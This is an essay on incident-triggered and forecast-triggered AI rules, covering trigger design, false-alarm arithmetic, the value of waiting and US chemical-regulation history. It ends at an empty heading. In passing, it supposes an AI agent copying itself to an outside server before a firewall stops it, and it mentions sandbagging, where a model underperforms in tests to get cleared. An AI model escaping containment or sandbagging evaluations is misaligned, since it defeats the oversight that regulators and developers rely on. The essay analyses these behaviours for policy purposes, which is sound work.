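# Incident-triggered and forecast-triggered AI rules, and the errors each produces

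## What a regulatory trigger is and how the two kinds differ

A regulatory trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that makes a rule, duty or power take effect. Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) use two kinds. An incident trigger depends on an observed event, usually one that has caused harm. For example, if someone uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the model's developer might have to report the break-in or withdraw the model. A forecast trigger depends on a prediction of future harm, which regulators or companies base on evidence such as the amount of computation used to build a model, its result on a test, or an expert estimate. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about which kind to rely on, since incident triggers may take effect too late and forecast triggers may restrict models that would never have hurt anyone.

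### The five parts of a trigger

Environmental regulators used triggers well before AI companies did. US land agencies had promised "adaptive management", which meant approving a project, watching its effects and adjusting. Critics complained that this left the agencies free to change nothing. Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, examined a remedy that some agencies tried, which was to write down beforehand what they would do "if monitoring information shows x or y". Under the plan for the Pinedale Anticline gas field in Wyoming, for example, if the mule deer population fell by 15 percent, the Bureau of Land Management would pick a countermeasure from an existing list, such as buying out leases or improving habitat.

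A complete trigger has five parts: a monitored signal, a threshold, a person or body who decides whether the signal has reached the threshold, a response, and a condition for ending the response.

The signal in Wyoming was a deer count, which depends on monitoring. Schultz and Nie found persistent disputes over who pays for monitoring, who designs it and who checks its quality. Where to set the threshold is partly a value judgment about how cautious to be. Schultz and Nie criticise wildlife laws that set it at the smallest population a species can survive with, because action then starts too late. An earlier "yellow-light" threshold can trigger more protection before the population falls to the "red-light" legal limit. Thresholds can also loosen a rule, as in Montana's plan, which allowed wolf hunting once the state had more than 20 breeding pairs.

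Who decides whether a trigger has been met matters most when its wording is vague. A salmon plan for the Columbia River promised rapid action after a "significant decline" in a species, so someone had to decide what counted as significant. Numerical triggers can also require judgment. A plan for Plum Creek's timberland had a trigger that applied if logging warmed streams by 1°C, but temperature readings alone can't show whether logging or a hot summer caused the warming. A regulator faces the same question of cause when it has to decide whether an AI model contributed to a crime.

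Either kind of trigger can lead to a response as light as a duty to file a report or as heavy as a halt in training. Humanitarian planners write the condition for ending the response into the trigger itself. Anticipation Hub's *Trigger database*, a collection of plans for acting ahead of disasters, has an entry for a "stop mechanism". One plan, for communities above 3,600 metres, ends the response if forecasts issued in the 48 hours after activation do not confirm the first one. Without such a clause, a response that began on thin evidence can stay in place after the evidence has changed.

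### Events and predictions

An incident trigger requires an event that caused harm or came close to it, while a forecast trigger requires only a sign from which someone infers that harm may follow. Both rest on observation, since a regulator can observe a company's computing bill as easily as an accident. When the sign is an amount of computation, lawmakers make the inference once, when they choose the threshold, whereas experts who are asked for an estimate make it anew each time. *Improving the representation of adaptation in climate change impact models* draws a similar distinction between adaptation to an "actual (reactive)" impact and adaptation to a "potential (anticipated)" one.

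The classification also depends on which harm is meant. *Anticipatory action* (2022), by staff of the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, describes a drought trigger for Chad with two parts. From March to June, officials check a rainfall forecast once a month, and the threshold is a 42.5 percent probability of below-average rain across at least a fifth of the region. In September, they check once how much vegetation has grown, and the threshold is 80 percent of the long-term average. OCHA calls the September check "observational". It is an incident trigger for drought, because the vegetation has already failed, but a forecast trigger for hunger, because the planners want aid to arrive before the hardship peaks.

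Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are harder to classify. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, starts copying itself to an outside server and a firewall stops it. A rule that responds to this event has an incident trigger, because something did go wrong. But nobody has been harmed, and the event matters only as evidence about the next attempt. The official who decides must judge what would have happened without the firewall, and a forecast requires the same kind of judgment. Near misses can also improve forecasts. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest using data on near misses and small-scale harm to work out which abilities in a model should count as too dangerous.

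A rule tied to the result of a dangerous-capability test has a forecast trigger, even though the result is an observed fact. Testers might ask a model to plan an intrusion into a computer network and find that it can. The test has harmed no one, and harm would also depend on other factors, such as those Koessler and colleagues mention: the number of malicious users, their skill and willingness, and how well society has prepared. If the model got out of the test environment and damaged a real company's systems, that would be an incident.

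Proposals sometimes mix incidents, forecasts and near misses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which sets out research questions about a possible halt to advanced AI development, gives examples of evidence that could trigger the halt. They include a small-scale disaster (an incident), highly capable AI systems (evidence for a forecast), and an AI system that attempts something its developers did not intend and fails (a near miss). The list is reasonable as a set of worrying developments, but to work as a trigger it would need a separate threshold for each item, and probably a different judge.

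An incident trigger is different from a law passed in response to a disaster. A duty to report an accident within some number of days is an incident trigger, because lawmakers wrote it beforehand and everyone knows what will set it off and what happens then. When a legislature passes a new law because of an accident, lawmakers have set no threshold or response in advance, and the accident only prompts them to start writing. Legislating after an accident can also be much slower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce for governments, points out that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years. The case for incident triggers therefore does not automatically apply to a proposal to wait for a serious accident and then legislate.

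### Compute, capability tests and frontier developers

Developers train an AI model by running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). A compute threshold is a forecast trigger set at a fixed amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP.

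Regulators use compute as a measurable proxy for danger, though the computation itself is harmless. Koessler and colleagues describe compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for its risk. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure but is only indirectly related to risk, so they would use it only as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise treats thresholds as a compromise between the property that ought to attract scrutiny and what people can measure in practice. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, which is an advantage because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes, we often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release.

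A capability threshold is a forecast trigger that applies when a model shows a set level of ability, or when testers cannot rule out that it has that ability. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Companies usually write capability thresholds as "if-then" commitments, which name an ability and the safety measures that will follow if a model has it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) urged companies to adopt such commitments promptly, to cover the time until regulation was ready. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls the named ability a "tripwire capability".

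These rules mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and the few companies that train them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model or system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. This threshold changes whenever a competitor releases something better, so a company cannot be sure in advance whether a planned model will count as frontier. Regulators more commonly use thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending, which a company can look up for itself.

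### One model under two rules

This hypothetical example involves a frontier model called Tern and a country worried about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals. The country's government is considering two rules.

| Part | Incident rule | Forecast rule |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Reports of attacks on hospitals | Planned training compute, then a test of hacking ability |
| Threshold | An attack that used the model closes a hospital for a day | Compute above a fixed amount; then a test that cannot rule out that the model would let a novice close a hospital |
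| Who decides | The regulator, after an investigation | The developer for compute, the regulator's testers for ability |
| Response | The developer suspends the model's hacking-related functions | The developer notifies the regulator before training; it may not release the model without added safeguards |
| Lifting | The regulator accepts a fix | A later test rules out the danger |

The developer plans Tern's training in January. Under the forecast rule, the planned compute is above the threshold, so the developer notifies the regulator before there is a model to test. Training ends in May. In June, the testers cannot rule out that Tern would let a novice shut down a hospital, so the developer spends until September adding safeguards. Under the incident rule, there is no notification, testing or added safeguards, and Tern goes on sale in June.

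Under the incident rule, the regulator cannot yet step in when criminals use Tern to get into a clinic's network in October. An administrator notices and cuts them off, so the clinic stays open and the event falls short of the threshold. The regulator could have stepped in if the drafters had included near misses. The following February, an attack closes a hospital for three days. The regulator takes until April to establish that the attackers used Tern, and only then does the developer suspend the functions. If the developer had published Tern's weights for anyone to download, even suspending the functions would achieve little, because nobody can recall published weights.

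The forecast rule produced a notification thirteen months before the attack and a restriction eight months before it. The incident rule produced a restriction two months after the attack. But the example favors the forecast rule because it includes an attack. If no criminal ever used Tern against a hospital, the forecast rule would have kept a useful model off the market for three months without any benefit, while the incident rule would have restricted nothing. If Tern instead performed worse in tests than in ordinary use, a pattern that researchers have seen in experiments and call sandbagging, the testers could wrongly clear it in June. Only the incident rule would then lead to a restriction. The regulator cannot know in June which of these cases it faces.

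### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call that position the "evidence dilemma". AI systems quickly become more capable, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. In their report, Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and do not say which error is worse.

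The dilemma is about when to act on incomplete evidence, which overlaps with the choice between triggers but is not identical to it. An early measure does the most lasting damage when it becomes entrenched and nobody can easily remove it, so a forecast trigger with a workable lifting condition risks less than a permanent ban passed on the same evidence. An incident trigger with its response already written loses less time than a legislature that begins drafting after the accident. Careful design can therefore reduce both risks, but it helps little where the first harm is both enormous and irreversible, or where a few months' delay destroys most of a product's value.

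Waiting does not guarantee good evidence either. Bengio and colleagues find that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to tell how well current safeguards work, and that developers keep much of what they know about their models private. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The first two problems weaken incident triggers, and the evaluation gap weakens forecasts.

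The evidence is stronger for some harms than for others. In research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found robust empirical evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that future capabilities might bring, they had to rely more on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Many cases of AI-generated fraud have already occurred that could meet an incident trigger. For a catastrophe that has never occurred, the first event to meet the trigger could be the catastrophe itself, unless a warning incident comes first, meaning a smaller event that is early and clear enough to act on.

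## False alarms, misses and the arithmetic of when to act

A regulator using a trigger can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a response when no serious harm was coming, and a miss is a failure to respond in time when serious harm was coming. A more sensitive trigger produces fewer misses but more false alarms. How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss depends on how bad each error is. Meteorologists have studied this trade-off since at least the 1950s, because anyone who receives storm warnings faces it. The same arithmetic applies to AI rules, but nobody has good figures to put into it.

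### Four outcomes

Suppose that in each period, such as a year, a catastrophe either is on the way or is not, and the trigger either goes off or does not. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) uses this setup for weather warnings and assigns a cost to each of the four possible outcomes. The paper assumes that protective action prevents the whole loss. Most responses to AI risks would prevent less than that, so the table below lets the response avert only part of the loss. C is the cost of the response, L is the loss from a catastrophe that nobody responds to, and e is the share of that loss that the response averts.

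| Outcome | Alarm? | Catastrophe on the way? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Yes | C + (1 − e)L |
| False alarm | Yes | No | C |
| Miss | No | Yes | L |
| Correct silence | No | No | 0 |

"On the way" means that the catastrophe would happen if nobody responded.

Three rates determine how often each outcome occurs. The base rate, s, is the share of periods in which a catastrophe is on the way. The hit rate, H, is the share of those periods in which the trigger goes off. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless periods in which it goes off. F is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false, but the two can differ greatly when catastrophes are rare.

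### The cut-off

Suppose a regulator thinks the chance of a catastrophe is p. If it responds, it pays C for certain and can expect to lose a further p(1 − e)L, because the response is imperfect. If it does nothing, its expected loss is pL. Responding is cheaper when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL,

which simplifies to C < peL, or

p > C/(eL).

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 in some unit, and a response that costs 20 would avert 80 percent of that loss. The cut-off probability for responding is 20/(0.8 × 1,000), which is 2.5 percent, or one in 40. A regulator that responds 40 times at exactly this probability can expect 39 false alarms and one real catastrophe. It spends 800 on the responses and averts a loss of 800, so it breaks even, and at any higher probability it comes out ahead. A trigger can therefore be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. However, the formula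 does not always justify acting on low probabilities. If the response cost 200, the cut-off would be 25 percent.

A lighter response does not always have a lower cut-off. Suppose a duty to notify the regulator costs 0.1 but averts 1 percent of the loss, because the regulator rarely acts on the notification. Its cut-off is 0.1/10, or 1 percent, which is not much lower than the cut-off for a response that costs 200 times as much.

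In 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu similar to the Spanish flu of 1918, as Hansen and Tickner describe in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole US population and set aside $135 million for vaccines. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size entirely, the cut-off for acting was a 1.9 to 3.5 percent chance of a pandemic. The pandemic never came, but the decision could still have been sound if officials had good reason to put the chance of one above a few percent.

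The programme reached only 40 million of about 200 million Americans. If it would have averted only a fifth of the loss, the cut-off rises to between 10 and 17 percent. The $135 million also leaves out harm from the response itself, which included some deaths, according to Hansen and Tickner.

### A forecast rule against an incident rule

The cut-off applies to a single decision. To compare two rules, a regulator needs to know the average cost of each over many periods. All the inputs in this example are invented. As before, the loss is 1,000, and the response costs 20 and is 80 percent effective. The base rate is 2 percent per period.

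The expected loss from doing nothing is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 per period. The expected loss from responding in every period is 20 + 0.02 × 200 = 24. So without further information, the regulator should do nothing, as the cut-off implies, since 2 percent is below 2.5 percent.

Suppose a forecast rule, perhaps one based on a capability test, has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

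| Outcome | Chance per period | Cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 20 + 200 = 220 | 3.52 |
| False alarm | 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098 | 20 | 1.96 |
| Miss | 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 1,000 | 4.00 |
| Correct silence | 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 9.48 |

The rule cuts the expected cost by more than half. It raises an alarm in 11.4 percent of periods (0.016 + 0.098), and 14 percent of those alarms are true (0.016/0.114). About six alarms in seven are false, even though the false-alarm rate is only 10 percent, because harmless periods outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1. Responding to each alarm is still worthwhile because 14 percent is far above the cut-off of 2.5 percent.

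*Predictability and economic value* scores weather forecasts from zero, for a forecast that saves nothing, to one, for a perfect forecast. With perfect foresight, the cost here would be 0.02 × 220 = 4.4, which is 15.6 less than the cost of doing nothing. The forecast rule saves 10.52, so its score is 10.52 / 15.6 = 0.67.

An incident rule has no test result to go on. It can avert a catastrophe only if a warning incident comes first. Let q be the share of catastrophes that follow such an incident. Suppose also that 3 percent of harmless periods contain an incident that looks equally alarming. The expected cost has three parts:

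- hits: 0.02 × q × 220 = 4.4q
- misses: 0.02 × (1 − q) × 1,000 = 20 − 20q
- false alarms: 0.98 × 0.03 × 20 = 0.588

These add up to 20.588 − 15.6q. The incident rule beats doing nothing if q is above 0.588/15.6, or about 3.8 percent. It beats the forecast rule if 20.588 − 15.6q is less than 9.48, which means q must be above 11.108/15.6, or about 71 percent.

The incident rule has fewer than a third as many false alarms, but it must still catch about 71% of catastrophes to match the forecast rule, because false alarms do little harm in this example. Having fewer of them lowers the incident rule's loss by 1.96 − 0.588 = 1.372 per period. Each additional percentage point of catastrophes caught lowers the loss by 0.156, so the reduction in false alarms makes up for catching about 9 percentage points fewer than the forecast rule's 80%. Someone who prefers the incident rule on these figures has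 to believe either that most catastrophes would be preceded by a warning incident or that the forecast is worse than the example supposes.

### What reverses the result

Both beliefs about AI are reasonable, and plausible inputs can reverse the result. Each row below changes only one input.

| Change | Doing nothing | Forecast rule | The incident rule beats the forecast rule if |
|---|---|---|---|
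| None | 20 | 9.48 | q > 71% |
| Forecast false-alarm rate of 30% | 20 | 13.40 | q > 46% |
| Forecast hit rate of 50% | 20 | 14.16 | q > 41% |
| Response costs 100 | 20 | 18.60 | q > 31% |
| Base rate of 0.2% | 2 | 2.75 | always, but q > 38% to beat doing nothing |
| Response to an incident averts only 40% | 20 | 9.48 | never |

A rule is better than doing nothing only if the share of its alarms that are true exceeds the cut-off, C/(eL). For the forecast rule that share is 14 percent. The cut-off reaches 14 percent when the response costs about 112, so above that cost the forecast rule is worse than doing nothing. A more costly response hurts the forecast rule most because that rule triggers the response more often.

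When dangerous periods are rarer, a smaller share of alarms are true. If the base rate falls to 0.2 percent, only 1.6 percent of the forecast rule's alarms are true. That is below the cut-off of 2.5 percent, so responding to an alarm does more harm than good on average. The test is as accurate as before, but there are now 499 harmless periods for every dangerous one.

Stephenson proves more generally that, as an event becomes rarer, a forecast can beat doing nothing only if its false-alarm rate also shrinks towards zero. For extreme weather, hit rates typically shrink as well, and Stephenson concludes that forecasters would then have to issue warnings much less often than the events occur. A test that goes off every few months is therefore poorly suited to forecasting a very rare AI catastrophe.

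The proof relies on the loss having an upper limit. If the catastrophe is ten times rarer but also ten times worse (L = 10,000), the forecast rule has an expected loss of 9.23, against 20 for doing nothing, and looks about as good as it did originally. Two people can agree on how accurate a test is and still disagree about the trigger, if one has in mind a closed hospital and the other human extinction. The formula can't settle that disagreement. With a loss of 1,000,000, the cut-off is a one in 40,000 chance, which no one can distinguish from one in 400,000 by testing a model, so whoever chooses L largely decides whether to act.

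Minimising the average loss may also be the wrong goal. The average is a reasonable guide for a farmer who loses a few crops over many winters, but a country cannot recover from some catastrophes. Stephenson works through an example in which a hazard occurs on one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The forecaster should accept a false-alarm rate of 8 percent to minimise the average loss, but 23 percent to limit losses in an unusually bad month. So a regulator whose main aim is to avoid ruin has some reason to tolerate more false alarms than the cut-off implies.

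### Late alarms and ignored alarms

The simple model assumes that an alarm either comes in time or does not come at all, but real alarms can come in time to do only a little good. In the last row of the table, the response to an incident averts 40 percent of the loss instead of 80, and the incident rule costs 20.588 − 7.6q. Even if a warning precedes every catastrophe, that is 12.99, well above the forecast rule's 9.48. The incident rule can beat the forecast rule only if the response averts at least 58 percent of the loss.

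Delay could make an incident rule less effective. In the example of the Tern model, the regulator needed two months to establish that the attackers had used it. Forecast rules can also be late, for instance if a developer publishes a model's weights before the testers have finished.

False alarms may also make people less likely to heed later warnings. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) modifies the weather model so that compliance with warnings depends on the false-alarm rate. A forecaster can then make the warnings more valuable by accounting for compliance when choosing the threshold. For AI, partial compliance could be particularly harmful. Suppose an alarm requires five developers to halt training, but after several false alarms one of them carries on. The other four still bear most of the cost, but the fifth may be able to cause the catastrophe alone. If partial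 compliance cut the share of the loss averted from 80 to 40 percent while the cost stayed at about 20, the cut-off would double to 5 percent.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The regulator can usually wait and learn more, rather than having to decide now or never as assumed so far. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and separate work by Henry the same year developed the idea that this option has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only when there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn in the meantime.

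Suppose the regulator puts the chance of catastrophe at 4 percent, which is above the cut-off. Responding now has an expected cost of 20 + 0.04 × 200 = 28, against 40 for never responding. But a study due in three months will establish whether the danger is real. If the regulator waits for the study and responds only if the danger is real, the expected cost is 0.04 × 220 = 8.8, provided no catastrophe happens in the meantime. Waiting is then much better than responding now, even though the probability was high enough to justify acting.

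Let w be the chance that a real danger turns into a catastrophe during the three months before the study is ready. Each such case adds 780 to the regulator's loss, so the expected loss from waiting becomes 8.8 + 0.04 × 780 × w, or 8.8 + 31.2w. Waiting remains better until w reaches 62 percent. If the regulator instead starts from 14 percent, the probability of a real danger after an alarm from the forecast rule, that threshold falls to 16 percent.

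The example makes waiting look better than it would be in practice, because real studies seldom settle a question completely. It also omits the most attractive option, a response that the regulator can reverse. If a three-month pause costs 2 and gives full protection while it lasts, then pausing and waiting for the study costs 10.8 in total. Starting from 4 percent, that is better than waiting without a pause when w exceeds 6.4 percent.

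US officials faced a version of this choice in 1976. Hansen and Tickner report that one member of the vaccine advisory committee suggested making the swine flu vaccine and stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others reportedly discussed this during a break and rejected it, because too many people might fall ill while the vaccine was being distributed. In the terms used here, they thought w was high. They had some evidence for this, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks began.

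Irreversibility can be a reason to act early as well as a reason to wait. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, distinguishes two kinds that "work in opposite directions". A power company that installs scrubbers to reduce pollution cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. An ecosystem may never recover from the pollution, which is a reason to act early. Both reasons get stronger when there is more uncertainty and when it resolves faster, so Pindyck offers no general formula for which outweighs the other. AI regulation involves both kinds of irreversibility, since a developer may permanently lose its lead if it halts a training run but cannot take back dangerous weights once it has published them.

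How quickly to adopt a risky technology depends on how people learn about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that this assumes people can learn about harms without using the technology. If people can discover harms only through use, delaying adoption also delays learning about them.

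Gans's model has two periods. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that it might also do damage of 10, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. With a 15 percent chance that AI is harmful, full adoption loses 0.5 on average in the first period (1 − 0.15 × 10), but it reveals whether AI is harmful. Society then drops AI if it is harmful and otherwise keeps the benefit, which is worth 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 on average. That gain exceeds the first-period loss, so full adoption is worthwhile, and it remains so as long as the chance of harm is below about 17 percent. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in this formula where the payoffs give a plus, which would make the threshold 21 percent.) If society cannot reverse adoption, the threshold drops to 5.5 percent.

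This is probably the best economic case for incident triggers, since they let people use a technology and respond to the harm that appears. The argument applies best to harms that start small and that society can reverse. Gans considers job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and mostly leaves out catastrophic risks. If the first clear evidence of harm is a catastrophe, the second period, in which society uses what it has learned, may have little value.

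Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back down. The firm is more willing to take risks than society because it bears less of the harm or gets more of the gains, and the regulator does not know how the firm learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how much the firm can scale up in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. This is a form of pacing, which means deliberately setting the speed at which capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. A speed limit allows some learning by use while preserving the option to stop. The regulator must still estimate the danger, because it sets the cap by working out how fast it would go if it controlled the technology itself, and that depends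 on how likely it thinks harm is at the outset.

Waiting also yields little evidence unless someone is looking for it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that scientists predicted damage from global warming and the ozone hole before they detected it, and that the predictions led people to check. A forecast can be useful for prompting such checks even when it is too weak to justify a burdensome response.

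AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from a US think tank, argues that ordinary risk management doesn't work when a regulator can't quantify the danger. Instead, it says, the regulator must compare the worst case of releasing a technology with the worst case of withholding it, and step in when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. That seems right as far as it goes, but two officials could follow this advice and reach opposite decisions.

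### What a quiet record can show

How strongly the absence of AI catastrophes so far supports the argument that their base rate is low depends on the length of the record. If the chance of a catastrophe is p in every period, the chance of n periods without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the largest p compatible with the record at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For n above 30, that p is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a new procedure and might conclude that it is safe.

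After 30 quiet periods the upper limit is 10 percent, four times the cut-off in the example. It takes 120 quiet periods to lower it to 2.5 percent. If the periods are years, no record of AI use is nearly long enough. Shorter periods don't help, because 120 quiet months only show that the chance is below 2.5 percent per month, which is about 26 percent per year. The rule also works only if the danger stays the same, so quiet years with weak models are little evidence about stronger ones.

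Using the upper limit as the estimate would be the opposite mistake. After 30 quiet periods, it would assign any new technology, however harmless, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe per period. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that upper limits can backfire this way when people use them in decisions. Arguing that "it is better to be candid than conservative", it recommends starting from an explicit prior, meaning an estimate made before seeing the record, and then updating it.

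Two people who apply the same formula to the same record can still reach opposite decisions if they start with different priors. Someone who first treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely will estimate 3.1 percent after 30 quiet periods, which is above the cut-off for responding. Someone who starts with an estimate of 2 percent, and gives it as much weight as 50 periods of experience, will estimate 1.25 percent after the same 30 periods, which is below the cut-off.

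### Successful prevention looks like a false alarm

Measuring a trigger's error rates from history requires sorting past alarms into true and false. But when an alarm prompts a response that prevents the harm, the record looks the same as it would for a false alarm.

Doctors know this problem from software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Doctors see the warning and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds up. When the hospital later compares predictions with outcomes, the model, a "victim of its own success", seems to have overestimated the risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* makes the more general point that predictions that were accurate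 when nobody acted on them may become inaccurate once people do.

The bias can be surprisingly large. Over 1,000 periods in the example, a catastrophe is on the way in 20. The forecast rule catches 16 of these, misses 4, and gives 98 false alarms. If the response prevents a catastrophe completely in 80 percent of cases and fails completely in the rest, the average loss is the same as before. The response then prevents about 13 of the 16 catastrophes that set off an alarm, and about 3 still happen.

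The more catastrophes the response to alarms prevents, the less accurate the trigger looks to a historian who counts only what happened. That historian finds about 7 catastrophes and puts the base rate at 0.7 percent instead of the true 2 percent. An alarm came before about 3 of the 7, so the hit rate seems to be 44 percent instead of 80 percent. Only 2.8 percent of the 114 alarms seem to have been true, instead of 14 percent. Because 2.8 percent is just above the cut-off of 2.5 percent, a rule that cuts expected losses by more than half looks barely worth keeping.

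Incident rules are subject to the same bias, though less obviously. The warning incident stays on record, so people can see that something went wrong, but not whether it would have led to anything worse. This ambiguity can also help regulators, who can claim credit for any quiet year whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

To count false alarms in environmental and health regulation, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and checked each against the scientific literature. They counted a case as a false alarm only if it had led to actual regulation and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met this standard: swine flu, warning labels on saccharin, US restrictions on food irradiation, and a campaign to plant extra corn against a blight that did not return. About a third of the 88 were real risks. Acid rain,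 for example, damaged some high-altitude forests, though critics had dismissed the risk. For another third, including mobile phones, the science was unsettled. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt but objected that it used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as "real". The number of false alarms does depend heavily on the standard of proof. The study calls a case a false alarm only when scientists are confident that there was no danger, so every unresolved case counts in the regulators' favour. Requiring the same confidence that there *was* a danger would produce a much longer list of false alarms from the same 88 cases.

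Four out of 88 is also not an error rate in either sense used here. The 88 are cases that critics complained about, not a sample of all precautionary regulation, so they do not show what share of alarms are false. Calculating the false-alarm rate would also require knowing how many harmless products and activities regulators looked at and left alone, and critics of overregulation have no reason to list those.

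## Burden of proof: what chemical regulation shows

A trigger also determines who has to prove what. While nobody knew whether the Tern model was dangerous, the incident rule left it on sale until the regulator could show that attackers had used it, and the forecast rule kept it off the market until the developer had added safeguards.

Chemical regulators have decades of experience with placing the burden of proof on either the regulator or the company. In the US, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) left existing chemicals on sale unless the regulator could prove they were too dangerous. The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, which took effect in 2007, requires companies to supply safety data before they sell a substance in quantity.

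### 62,000 chemicals

About 62,000 chemicals were already on the US market when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its reviews in 1979, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) let them all stay. To restrict one, EPA needed "substantial evidence" that it posed an "unreasonable risk", which the Act did not define. EPA also had to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection. The Act's wording made this a forecast trigger, since EPA could act against a chemical that "will present" such a risk. But by 2005 EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

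Part of the difficulty was that EPA needed evidence about an existing chemical before it could make companies test it. The agency had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced a lot of it and exposure might be substantial. It also had to find that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. EPA officials told GAO that issuing a testing rule could take 2 to 10 years. Of the 62,000 chemicals, the agency had required tests for fewer than 200 and had internally reviewed about 2 percent.

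In 1998, EPA reviewed the public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in large amounts. It checked for six basic kinds of information on toxicity and on what happens to each chemical in the environment. Only 7 percent of the chemicals had all six, and 43 percent had none.

Companies had little reason to fill these gaps. A company that learned that its product posed a substantial risk had to tell EPA immediately, but it generally had no duty to look for such risks. Testing cost money and could produce evidence against the product that the company would then have to report. An AI law would create the same incentive not to test if it made developers report any dangerous behaviour they found but did not make them test for it.

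### How the asbestos ban fell

Asbestos should have been easy to regulate. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 health studies, and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned asbestos in almost all products. Manufacturers sued, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1991).

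The case was more about whether EPA had justified a ban than about whether asbestos was dangerous. As GAO explains, the court wanted EPA to start with the least burdensome option and work upwards, comparing the costs and benefits of each. EPA had not calculated the risk that would remain under intermediate measures, because it believed no level of exposure was safe. The court was especially critical of bans on products without substitutes. It also worried, reasonably, that cars might crash more often with asbestos-free brakes.

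EPA had strong evidence about the loss, L, in the cut-off for acting, C/(eL). It lost the case because it had not estimated the cost and effectiveness of every milder response, and more deaths from asbestos would not have supplied those estimates. A law with a trigger that is easy to meet can therefore still be very hard to use if the regulator must also prove that no milder response would be enough.

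By 2005, EPA had issued no further restrictions on existing chemicals under this part of TSCA. *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026) counts the "least burdensome" wording, as the court read it, among the law's most debilitating limitations. Meanwhile, the EU and a number of other countries had largely banned asbestos, as GAO noted in 2009.

### The 2016 reform and the second ban

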